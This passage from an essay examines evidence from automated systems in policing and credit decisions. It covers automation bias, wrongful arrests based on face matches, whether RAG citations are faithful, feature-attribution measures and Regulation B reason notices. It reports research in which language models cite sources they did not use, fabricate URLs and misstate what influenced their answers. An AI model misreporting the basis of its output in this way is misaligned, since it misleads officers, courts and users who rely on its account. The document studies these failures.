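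A police stop can be lawful even if the officer who makes it does not know the facts that justify it. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police stopped a man because another department had circulated a flyer saying he was wanted for questioning about a robbery. The Supreme Court allowed officers to rely on such a flyer if the department that issued it had specific facts supporting a reasonable suspicion.

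A judge can question the detective who wrote a flyer, but there may be no such person behind a software lead. The facts could still be in the database, and an analyst might be able to retrieve the records behind an address. But if nobody looked at those records before the raid, no person decided because of them. The basis condition could then be met only within the software, and a court would need evidence about how the software produced the score.

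### Can a reviewer supply the missing reasons?

Agencies often propose to solve this by having a person review the output, and the EU's exclusion for AI that supports a human assessment depends on such a reviewer. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when better information contradicts it, suggest that reviewers often do not form their own judgement.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the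 gauges were reliable.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

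These radiologists had the facts, since they could see the image throughout. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because no patient's health depended on their answers and the first ten suggestions encouraged trust. But an officer who reads a route score before looking at the driver's file is in a similar position, and probably has less training in reading files than a radiologist has in reading mammograms.

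People do not always defer to automated recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied workers who answered calls about suspected child abuse in a Pennsylvania county. A software fault had made a risk tool show wrong scores for some families. The workers were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. According to the figures the EU's highest court cited, airline passenger units also rejected most of their automated matches.

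The child-welfare workers had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. Grace Knowles, whose story Stanley tells, had to supply such information herself. In September 2025, an officer pulled her over after she left New Orleans, saying she had stayed in the left lane too long. He later told her that her travel pattern looked suspicious. His system showed no camera records of her in New Orleans, so he doubted she had been there. She showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum she had visited, and he relaxed.

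The officer first treated a gap in the data as a sign that she was lying, and he was willing to change his mind only after he had stopped her. If a reviewer had considered innocent explanations before the stop, the lack of records might have seemed unremarkable.

Reviewers can examine the facts before they see the AI's output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for example by making their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less. A police force could require an officer to write down the grounds for a stop before the screen shows the score. A judge could then compare those grounds with the score, and the officer could not copy reasons from the model. But if the officer sees only the cars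 the model has already flagged, the choice of whom to consider still depends on the score.

### Arrests on a face match

Face recognition is a harder test of review because the software selects people who look like the culprit. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues gave participants a photograph and a list of similar faces that software had selected from passport images. For adult faces, participants made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

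In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera with his old driving licence photograph. An investigator had then shown six photographs, including his, to a security contractor, who chose him even though she had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. The police held Williams for about 30 hours. The match report was marked as only a lead that did not establish probable cause for an arrest.

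The contractor's choice depended heavily on the first piece of evidence, so it added less than independent evidence would have. In an invented example, a witness picks the real culprit from a set of photographs 70% of the time and a random innocent man 10% of the time. Her choice then multiplies the odds of guilt by seven, raising its probability from 50% to about 88%. But software has chosen this man because he resembles the culprit. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, her choice raises the probability only to about 58%.

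Detroit police repeated the mistake in 2023 when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. Software had matched her with a woman on video, and the victim had then picked her photograph. Nobody had described the culprit as pregnant. Woodruff's visible pregnancy was strong evidence against the match, but the police either did not look for it or did not give it enough weight.

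Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or solely because a witness chose the person's photograph directly after a face match. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they show a witness the photograph. The agreement also requires training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

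The rule about photographs is the most useful part, because it stops the software from creating its own corroboration. Enforcement matters too. *The Washington Post*'s *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this violated the department's own policy. A written requirement to corroborate had not been enough, so it is too early to call Detroit's agreement a success just because its wording is stronger.

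Other agencies may be moving the opposite way. Laperruque cites at least three reported cases over the past year in which someone spent months in jail after a false match. He also quotes Bennie Thompson, a senior Democratic congressman, as saying that ICE officials called an apparent match from the agency's face recognition app "definitive" and said an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship. If that account is right, officers are allowed to decide against a checkable fact about the person.

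Rules that require a second piece of evidence can also fail if police look only for evidence that supports their suspicion. Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Hugo Parra, whom San Diego police arrested in November 2025 over an attempted carjacking at gunpoint. The police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo and a man in a grey hoodie. Parra was wearing a white hoodie in a friend's car that roughly matched the description. The police had a plate-reader alert and a witness statement, so a rule requiring two sources might not have prevented the arrest. But the lawsuit alleges that they should have known from the alert's timestamp that it was the wrong car, because the camera had recorded it five miles from the crime.

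## Attribution of an output to its sources

Attribution means linking an output to the source said to support or produce it. For example, an officer who has to review a driver's file before stopping her might ask a language model to read it. Many such systems cite the document each sentence of an answer supposedly comes from. Such citations might have helped the immigration officer in Oregon, who did not know what data his lead was based on. But a document can support a sentence without having produced it, and most checks on citations test only for support.

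### From a question to a cited answer

These systems usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant text and a language model writes an answer from it. Suppose the officer asks whether anyone has seen the driver with drugs.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents in the police archive into short passages, often of about 100 words.
2. A search program ranks the passages by how well they match the question. Some programs count shared words and give rare words more weight, while others compare numerical representations of meaning.
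3. The system copies the best few passages into the model's prompt and numbers them. It adds the question and an instruction to cite the passages.
4. The model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It might write that a detective saw the driver accept a bag of pills, followed by a marker pointing to passage 2, the detective's note.

The model generates a citation marker in the same way as the words before it, even though the marker looks like a record of where the sentence came from. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *VeriCite* that such systems typically treat citations as regular tokens. No part of the system logs which passage influenced the sentence. The sentence may also draw on what the model's parameters retain from training (parametric memory).

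Other systems write the answer first, then search for matching passages to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that these citations cannot reflect how the system produced the answer, because it looked for them only afterward.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation has to meet three requirements:

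- The document was among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model already had the answer from training and then attached a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same text in both cases. A model could also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

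The third requirement applies the basis condition to a sentence. It would matter in the driver's case if the archive also held an anonymous rumour that she buys pills. The model might write its sentence because of the rumour but cite the detective's note, which says much the same. An officer who opened the note would find that it agreed with the answer, but would not learn that the system would have written the same sentence about a driver with only a rumour in her file.

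### How people and programs check for support

The usual standard for support is called "attributable to identified sources". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced it for human annotators in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. According to Qian and colleagues, annotators first decide whether a statement needs an outside source, then check that it has one and that the two agree.

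Because human annotation is slow and expensive, researchers often use an entailment checker instead. This model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check a citation, a program uses the cited passage as the premise and the sentence that cites it as the hypothesis. If the detective's note reads "she accepted an open bag of pills", it entails that the driver received pills but not that she paid for them, so a good checker would reject a sentence saying that she bought them.

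Many citations from commercial systems fail even this test. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web links, and used another model to judge the links. For the commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

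Such figures depend heavily on the judge and its instructions. Onweller and colleagues' judge failed any claim it was uncertain about, which lowers the scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. It notes that such benchmarks do not check whether the cited URLs ever existed, and reports that 3% to 13% of URLs were fabricated.

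A system can also lose the link between a statement and its source when several models pass text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in fewer than 15% of the sampled sentences. In one system, a component that combined search results into research notes made mistakes in 71% of them. Some of the mistakes were true statements that had lost their citations. An officer who reads a summary of summaries would face the same risk.

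### The planting test

Checking whether a source produced a sentence requires an experiment. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that a model should not cite an irrelevant document if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give answers with citations. They took short phrases from the model's answers, added each one to the end of a different document and asked the question again.

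When they planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The figure rose to 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The test had no control, so it could not show how many of these citations would have appeared without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The model received five passages per question and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. A program then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and appended them to a passage the sentence had not cited. The original source stayed in the prompt.

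In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary.

The control for this version omits the four planted words, which makes the prompt identical to the original. Because the researchers had set the model to choose the most probable token every time, it produces its original answer, which did not cite the altered passage for that sentence. The control rate is therefore zero, so the planted words caused all the changes in citation.

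Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had developed from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs, in this case mainly for correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage for each of four sets of questions.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
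|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The only statistically significant change, R-Search's increase on RAGTruth, was for the worse. The experiment would probably have missed differences much smaller than seven percentage points. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they were trained to search for their own, so they might cite differently in normal use. Still, one would expect this result, because the reward gave no credit for citing the right passage.

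The control mattered more in another version, where the program planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Planting the words raised the rate at which the model cited that passage for the sentence that supplied them by 11 to 20 percentage points. Counting citations anywhere in the answer would not show this effect, because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited. By that count, the model cited the passage in 100% of cases without the planted words and in 79% to 90% with them.

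Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on two of the Wikipedia sets, but their test measures only how often four copied words can move a citation. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage both times and picked its citation by matching words. A citation that stayed in place might also be unfaithful, if the model knew the answer from training. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing a passage after the words are added to it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. That defence seems weak in the Ledger case, since "Heath Ledger plays the" does not say whom he plays. The test does show that matching words can determine a citation even when a better source is available.

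### The value-substitution test

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the passages in its prompt or from memory, rather than checking which passages it cited. They found a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original value, it had relied on memory, since that value was no longer in the prompt. They discarded answers that gave neither value, about a fifth of the cases.

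In one case, they changed the passages so that the first iPhone came out in 1967. The model wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967 and cited two of the passages. The answer was absurd, but the model had used its sources. In another case, the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The model gave the true date, 1977, and cited three passages that contradicted it.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answers from memory |
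|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, perhaps because they have memorized more, though the differences among the three largest are less certain. The model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama answered from memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four models with 3 billion parameters or more included a citation in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their answers from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used a source.

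The rates also depend on how implausible the false value is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years from the truth, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting a source that dates the iPhone to the nineteenth century is sensible, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate for ordinary use. The largest Qwen model sometimes repeated the false date but added that the source seemed to be wrong.

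An early version of the test left the original value in the passages' titles. A model could copy "2016" from a heading while the text below said 2029, and the researchers would have counted the answer as recalled from memory. Correcting this cut the 7-billion-parameter model's measured rate of answers from memory from 18.7% to 8.2%. Anyone who runs such a test on a police file would have to change the fact everywhere it appears, including in file names and summaries.

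### Why support checkers miss this

Abbas and colleagues used an entailment checker to try to detect which answers the models gave from memory. It averaged 0.51 across the six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three other checkers did little better.

A model that answers from memory tends to attach a passage that agrees with what it has written, and the checker tests only for agreement. If the archive and the model's memory both give 1977, a faithful citation and a post-rationalised one consist of the same sentence and the same passage, so no checker can tell them apart by reading the text.

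The experiment's result combines a fundamental limit with a weakness that a better checker might fix. The altered passages gave 1952 where the answer gave 1977, so a good checker should have detected the contradiction. This checker missed it, and on the 7-billion-parameter model it even gave slightly higher support scores to answers from memory. Fixing the weakness would help an officer find wrong citations, but it would not show whether a correct citation was faithful.

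### Estimating influence by removing passages

ContextCite, a method introduced in 2024, estimates how much each passage in the prompt influenced a sentence in the model's output. It repeatedly removes a random set of passages and records how likely the model is to produce the same sentence without them. It then fits a simple formula that predicts this likelihood based on which passages were present. Each passage's weight in the formula is its estimated influence. The method needs 32 to 256 runs of the model for each claim.

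Suppose the model, given the whole file, is 90% likely to write that the driver received pills, but 20% likely whenever the detective's note is missing. The formula would give the note a large weight. But if the file also contains a supervisor's summary of the note, removing either document alone might change almost nothing, because the model can rely on the other. A sentence that the model could write from memory would also remain likely after most removals.

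Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on one Qwen model with 64 random removals per claim. It scored 0.507 at separating answers from memory from answers based on the passages, which is no better than guessing. They argue that removing a passage measures how much it contributes to a sentence's likelihood, which is a different question from where the sentence came from. This was one model and mostly one kind of fact, so the result does not make ContextCite useless for finding influential passages. It does suggest that a high weight should not count as proof of origin. (General measures of which inputs mattered to a model run into related problems.)

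The best method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, but it mostly detected which claims the model could produce without the passages. Of 220 such claims for the 7-billion-parameter model, 191 still followed the altered passages when the model was given them. If a system used this method to warn readers about answers from memory, fewer than half of its warnings would be right.

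### Inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They asked the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied the internal values of one component from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

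Van Dort and Heuss found that many components contributed to whether the model cited a source, and no single one controlled it. An early step depended on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. For example, "Uganda" in the question matched "Uganda" in a document about its capital. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited the document. Strengthening the citing components by 20% made the model add over 90% of the citations it had previously missed and hardly changed its answers.

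This suggests that the model may choose its answer and its citation through partly separate processes. It would also help explain the Ledger case, where the planted words included the actor's name. But van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produced the answer, so they could not show how far the two processes overlap. They studied one fairly small model, mainly on questions with a single document.

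### Evidence from larger models

The largest model in the substitution test had 14 billion parameters, and all the models tested are far weaker than current commercial ones. Larger models retain more from training, which could make post-rationalisation more common. But they may also be better at following an instruction to use only the passages, so the Qwen results can't be safely extrapolated to them.

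Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten scientific papers for each of 47 questions. Every paper that Claude cited was relevant, as were about 90% of those GPT-5.5 cited, but the cited papers supported only 53% of Claude's claims and 42% of GPT-5.5's. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models answered mostly from memory. They may be right, since all ten papers together supported only about 55% of each model's claims. However, their test measured whether the papers supported the claims, which doesn't show whether the models used the papers. They also relied on a single model to judge support and did not check its judgments against those of people.

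Some evidence suggests that large models do not simply recite what they remember. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented names, numbers and dates. All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, became less accurate on questions that required reasoning about the changed facts, but their wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones. Familiar facts seem to help a model read a document in ways that a test for recited answers would miss.

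The most direct evidence on commercial models concerns users' suggestions, not documents. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models questions along with a suggested answer, and told them to state what they had relied on. They also asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer when it was included, but gave it at most once in those four attempts.

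Nine of the models acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited the suggestion in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. The models' average accuracy across the two kinds of case was between 50% and 66%, and guessing would score 50%. There is little reason to trust a model's report that a document changed its answer if the model cannot report that a user's suggestion did.

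Zhou and colleagues also showed that training can improve this. They ran the removal test on a model's own answers and trained it to name a source only when removing that source would have changed the answer. One open model's score rose from 49% to 86%. Training on suggestions alone made attribution worse for other kinds of information, including retrieved passages, so developers would have to train a model on the kinds of source it will actually cite. Unlike the agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested, this model received direct training in attribution. (Whether a model's written reasoning reveals such influences is a separate problem.)

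Most of the test questions concern films, products and historical events that probably appeared in a model's training data, whereas a model is unlikely to have memorized anything about a private driver in a police archive. In the substitution test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on memory for 13.2% of the facts it could produce without the passages, but for only 2.9% of the others. A sentence about what the detective saw is therefore fairly likely to come from some document in the file, though not necessarily the cited one. But the model could write that the driver's trip "suggests smuggling" based on general associations between night driving and crime, and then cite the camera record, which shows only the trip.

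### What a citation establishes about the driver

For the fact condition, a citation mainly gives the officer a place to look. He can open the detective's note and ask the detective about it, which is much better than having only a score. But a perfectly accurate citation can still point to a false record. A system that cited the Los Angeles list of stolen cars would have reported the list correctly even when a car on it was no longer stolen.

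The support condition concerns whether the sentence justifies the stop, which is what a court would ask. An entailment checker tests only whether the passage supports the sentence. The camera record fully supports the statement that the driver took the back road at night, but this does little to justify the stop, because nearly everyone who makes that trip is innocent.

A citation shows very little about whether the basis condition is met. Even if every citation in the summary is faithful, the citations show only where the summary's sentences came from. If the route model flagged the driver first and a language model then searched her file for reasons, the whole summary is a post-rationalisation of the flag. The citations could help show why the police stopped her only if the officer read the summary before deciding to stop her and relied on it. Even then, a court would need evidence that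 the cited note had produced the sentence in the summary.

An outsider who can read the cited documents can check the facts and their support without the language model. To test whether the note produced the sentence, the outsider would also need permission to change the note and run the system again. The agency would have to keep the exact prompt, including the passages that the answer did not cite, and the version of the model that wrote the answer. This substitution test needs no access to the model's parameters, so a vendor could allow it without revealing them.

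## Explanations of which inputs mattered

A citation can link a sentence to a document, but a route score is a single number. To find out where such a number came from, people often use programs that estimate how much each input, or "feature", contributed to it. Researchers call this feature attribution. For the driver, it might show that the short trip counted most towards her flag, followed by the back road and the hour.

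An officer will probably believe such a list if it matches what he expected, but that does not make it correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

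Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

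They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies a model and so loses information. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and decide when that is good enough.

### How Shapley values divide a score

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several kinds of methods for estimating an input's importance. Some delete or replace an input and measure the change in output, some calculate how steeply the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and some fit a simpler model around one case. Another family uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a group's winnings among its members.

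To compute them, a program starts with none of the inputs, adds them one at a time and records how much each addition changes the score. It does this for every possible order, then averages the changes for each input. For example, with the whole night trip treated as one input, the route formula with a detective's note added gave a score of 0.02 with neither the trip nor the note, 0.62 with only the trip, 0.73 with only the note and 0.996 with both.

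| Order | Added by the trip | Added by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Trip first | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Note first | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The two Shapley values add up to the whole rise in the score, apart from rounding. They attribute part of the rise to each input, but the larger value for the note does not mean that leaving out the note would have kept the driver from being flagged.

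Ten inputs can be added in about 3.6 million orders, so programs usually estimate the averages from a sample of those orders. They also replace each missing input with a stand-in, called the baseline. Here it was zero, but it could be the value from a reference case or an average over many people. A different baseline can produce different Shapley values for the same score.

### Three measures of faithfulness

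Since reading an explanation cannot settle whether it is faithful, researchers change the inputs and compare the model's response with what the explanation would lead them to expect. Three common measures are:

- sufficiency = score with all inputs − score with only the named inputs
- comprehensiveness = score with all inputs − score without the named inputs
- infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

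Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to explanations that name a set of inputs. A low sufficiency value is good because it means the named inputs nearly reproduce the score by themselves. A high comprehensiveness value is good because it means the score falls without them. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each input a number. The tester alters some inputs, uses those numbers to predict how far the score will fall, and squares the error, so a low value is good.

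Suppose a simple model gives a driver a score of 0.9 if her file contains a detective's note (fact A), a recording of her taking a hidden package (fact B), or both, and 0.2 if it contains neither. Her file contains both, and the explanation for her score is "because of A".

With only A, the score is still 0.9, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, a perfect result. Without A, the score is also 0.9 because B remains, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, as if A had no influence. The explanation "because of A and B" also has a sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is 0.7.

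Both measures are correct. "Because of A" can mean that A was enough for the score, which is true, or that the score depended on A, which is false. An officer defending the stop might want the first meaning, while a defence lawyer who has just shown the note to be false would care about the second.

Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. The Shapley values for A and B are 0.35 each. If the tester removes only one fact at a time, the score doesn't change, so an explanation that gives both facts zero has a perfect infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values have about 0.12. If the tester also removes both facts together and weights the three tests equally, the Shapley values do better, with an infidelity of about 0.08 against 0.16 for the explanation that gives both facts zero.

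### Why the measures disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that these three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They built a model that produced a score of 20 from four inputs, and compared three explanations of that score. Each explanation gives every input a number, and the two inputs with the highest numbers count as the ones that mattered according to that explanation.

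| Numbers given to inputs 1 to 4 | Inputs named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best of the three on one measure. The first explanation predicts exactly what happens when the tester removes a single input. For instance, removing input 1 lowers the score by 12. But inputs 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1, so this explanation comes last on sufficiency. The example shows that the measures can conflict, but not how often they do. A developer free to choose the measure could pick the one that favours its own explanation.

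Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices that every measure makes:

- What the explanation claims about the model, for example that the named inputs were enough or that the score depended on them.
- Which altered inputs the tester compares with the original.
- How the tester combines the results into one number.

They rewrote eight published measures in these terms and could reproduce each one exactly. This suggests that the measures disagree because they calculate different things, so more accurate measurement would not end the disagreement. In their view, faithfulness requires an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model but does not specify which claim.

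This conclusion depends partly on which measures the paper selected. All eight test an explanation by how a fixed model's score responds to changed inputs. The paper acknowledges that someone who thinks an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's internal computation would disagree about the concept of faithfulness itself. Still, the argument works well for the measures it covers. For example, nobody can say whether the explanation "because of A" is accurate before deciding what it claims.

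So a developer who reports a high faithfulness score must also justify the measure. Shanklin and colleagues think the justification should come from the setting: the form of the explanation, what it is meant to explain, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purposes of that disclosure.

### The reasons for refusing credit

US credit law is the test case for these explanations because it demands a decision-maker's true reasons more clearly than most laws do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the rule that the notice must state the "principal reason(s) for the adverse action" and accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored".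 When a lender uses a scoring system, the official interpretation of Regulation B requires the lender to list only factors that the system scored and to include every principal reason.

This is a form of the basis condition, because a true statement about the applicant is not enough if it played no part in the refusal. The law requires much less on support, since the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If it refused her because of a short credit history, it has to tell her so, but the notice need not show that people with short histories are bad at repaying loans.

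Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes for the notices. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, but this works only if lenders cannot substitute a harmless reason for the real one. The notices are also meant to help applicants see where they fell short and correct mistakes in their records.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, once gave lenders guidance about AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions based on complex algorithms. Further guidance (CFPB, 2023) addressed whether lenders using AI could pick reasons from the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms even when those reasons were inaccurate or too general. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the CFPB said that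 in many circumstances lenders could not rely on the checklist.

The bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with much of its other guidance. The withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the official interpretation, so lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons, including when a model makes the decision.

Regulation B also changed on 21 July 2026, when an amendment took effect. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), from a consumer advocacy group, dates the test to 1977 and argues that removing it contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. The amendment kept the notice requirement and the ban on deliberately treating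 people differently. Accurate notices arguably matter more now, because proving deliberate discrimination depends on knowing what the lender relied on.

The law firm Cooley's page *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)* summarises the bureau's report on the first half of 2026, which describes greatly reduced enforcement and supervision. The bureau may therefore be less likely to take action against a lender that sends inaccurate notices, though the lender is still breaking the law.

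### Choosing the principal reasons

The official interpretation does not require a particular method of selecting reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent. Their program compares the applicant's score with that of a reference profile the model would approve. It groups related inputs into factors that a notice could mention, such as credit history, and divides the difference between the scores among those factors. The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons.

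The reference profile can change the reasons given for a decision. In an invented scoring system, a lender adds one risk point for each missed payment and one for every 10% of available credit an applicant uses. It refuses anyone with more than six points. An applicant with three missed payments who uses 60% of her credit has nine points, so the lender refuses her.

Compared with someone who barely passes, with one missed payment and 50% of their credit in use, she has two extra points for missed payments and one for credit use, so missed payments are the main reason. Compared with an excellent customer, who has no missed payments and uses 10%, she has three extra points for missed payments and five for credit use, so credit use becomes the main reason.

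Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused her rather than approved her. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

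Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In another of the paper's examples, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score (measured in log-odds, like z in the route formula), but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
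|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, but correcting the applicant's credit use would lower her risk more than correcting either one. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails when either of two factors can trigger a penalty by itself. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter, just as removing only A or only B left the driver's score at 0.9. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule should govern the notices, but their analysis shows that a lender defending its choice of reasons must explain why having the largest share of the score makes a factor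 a principal reason, not just point out that Shapley values divide the score consistently.

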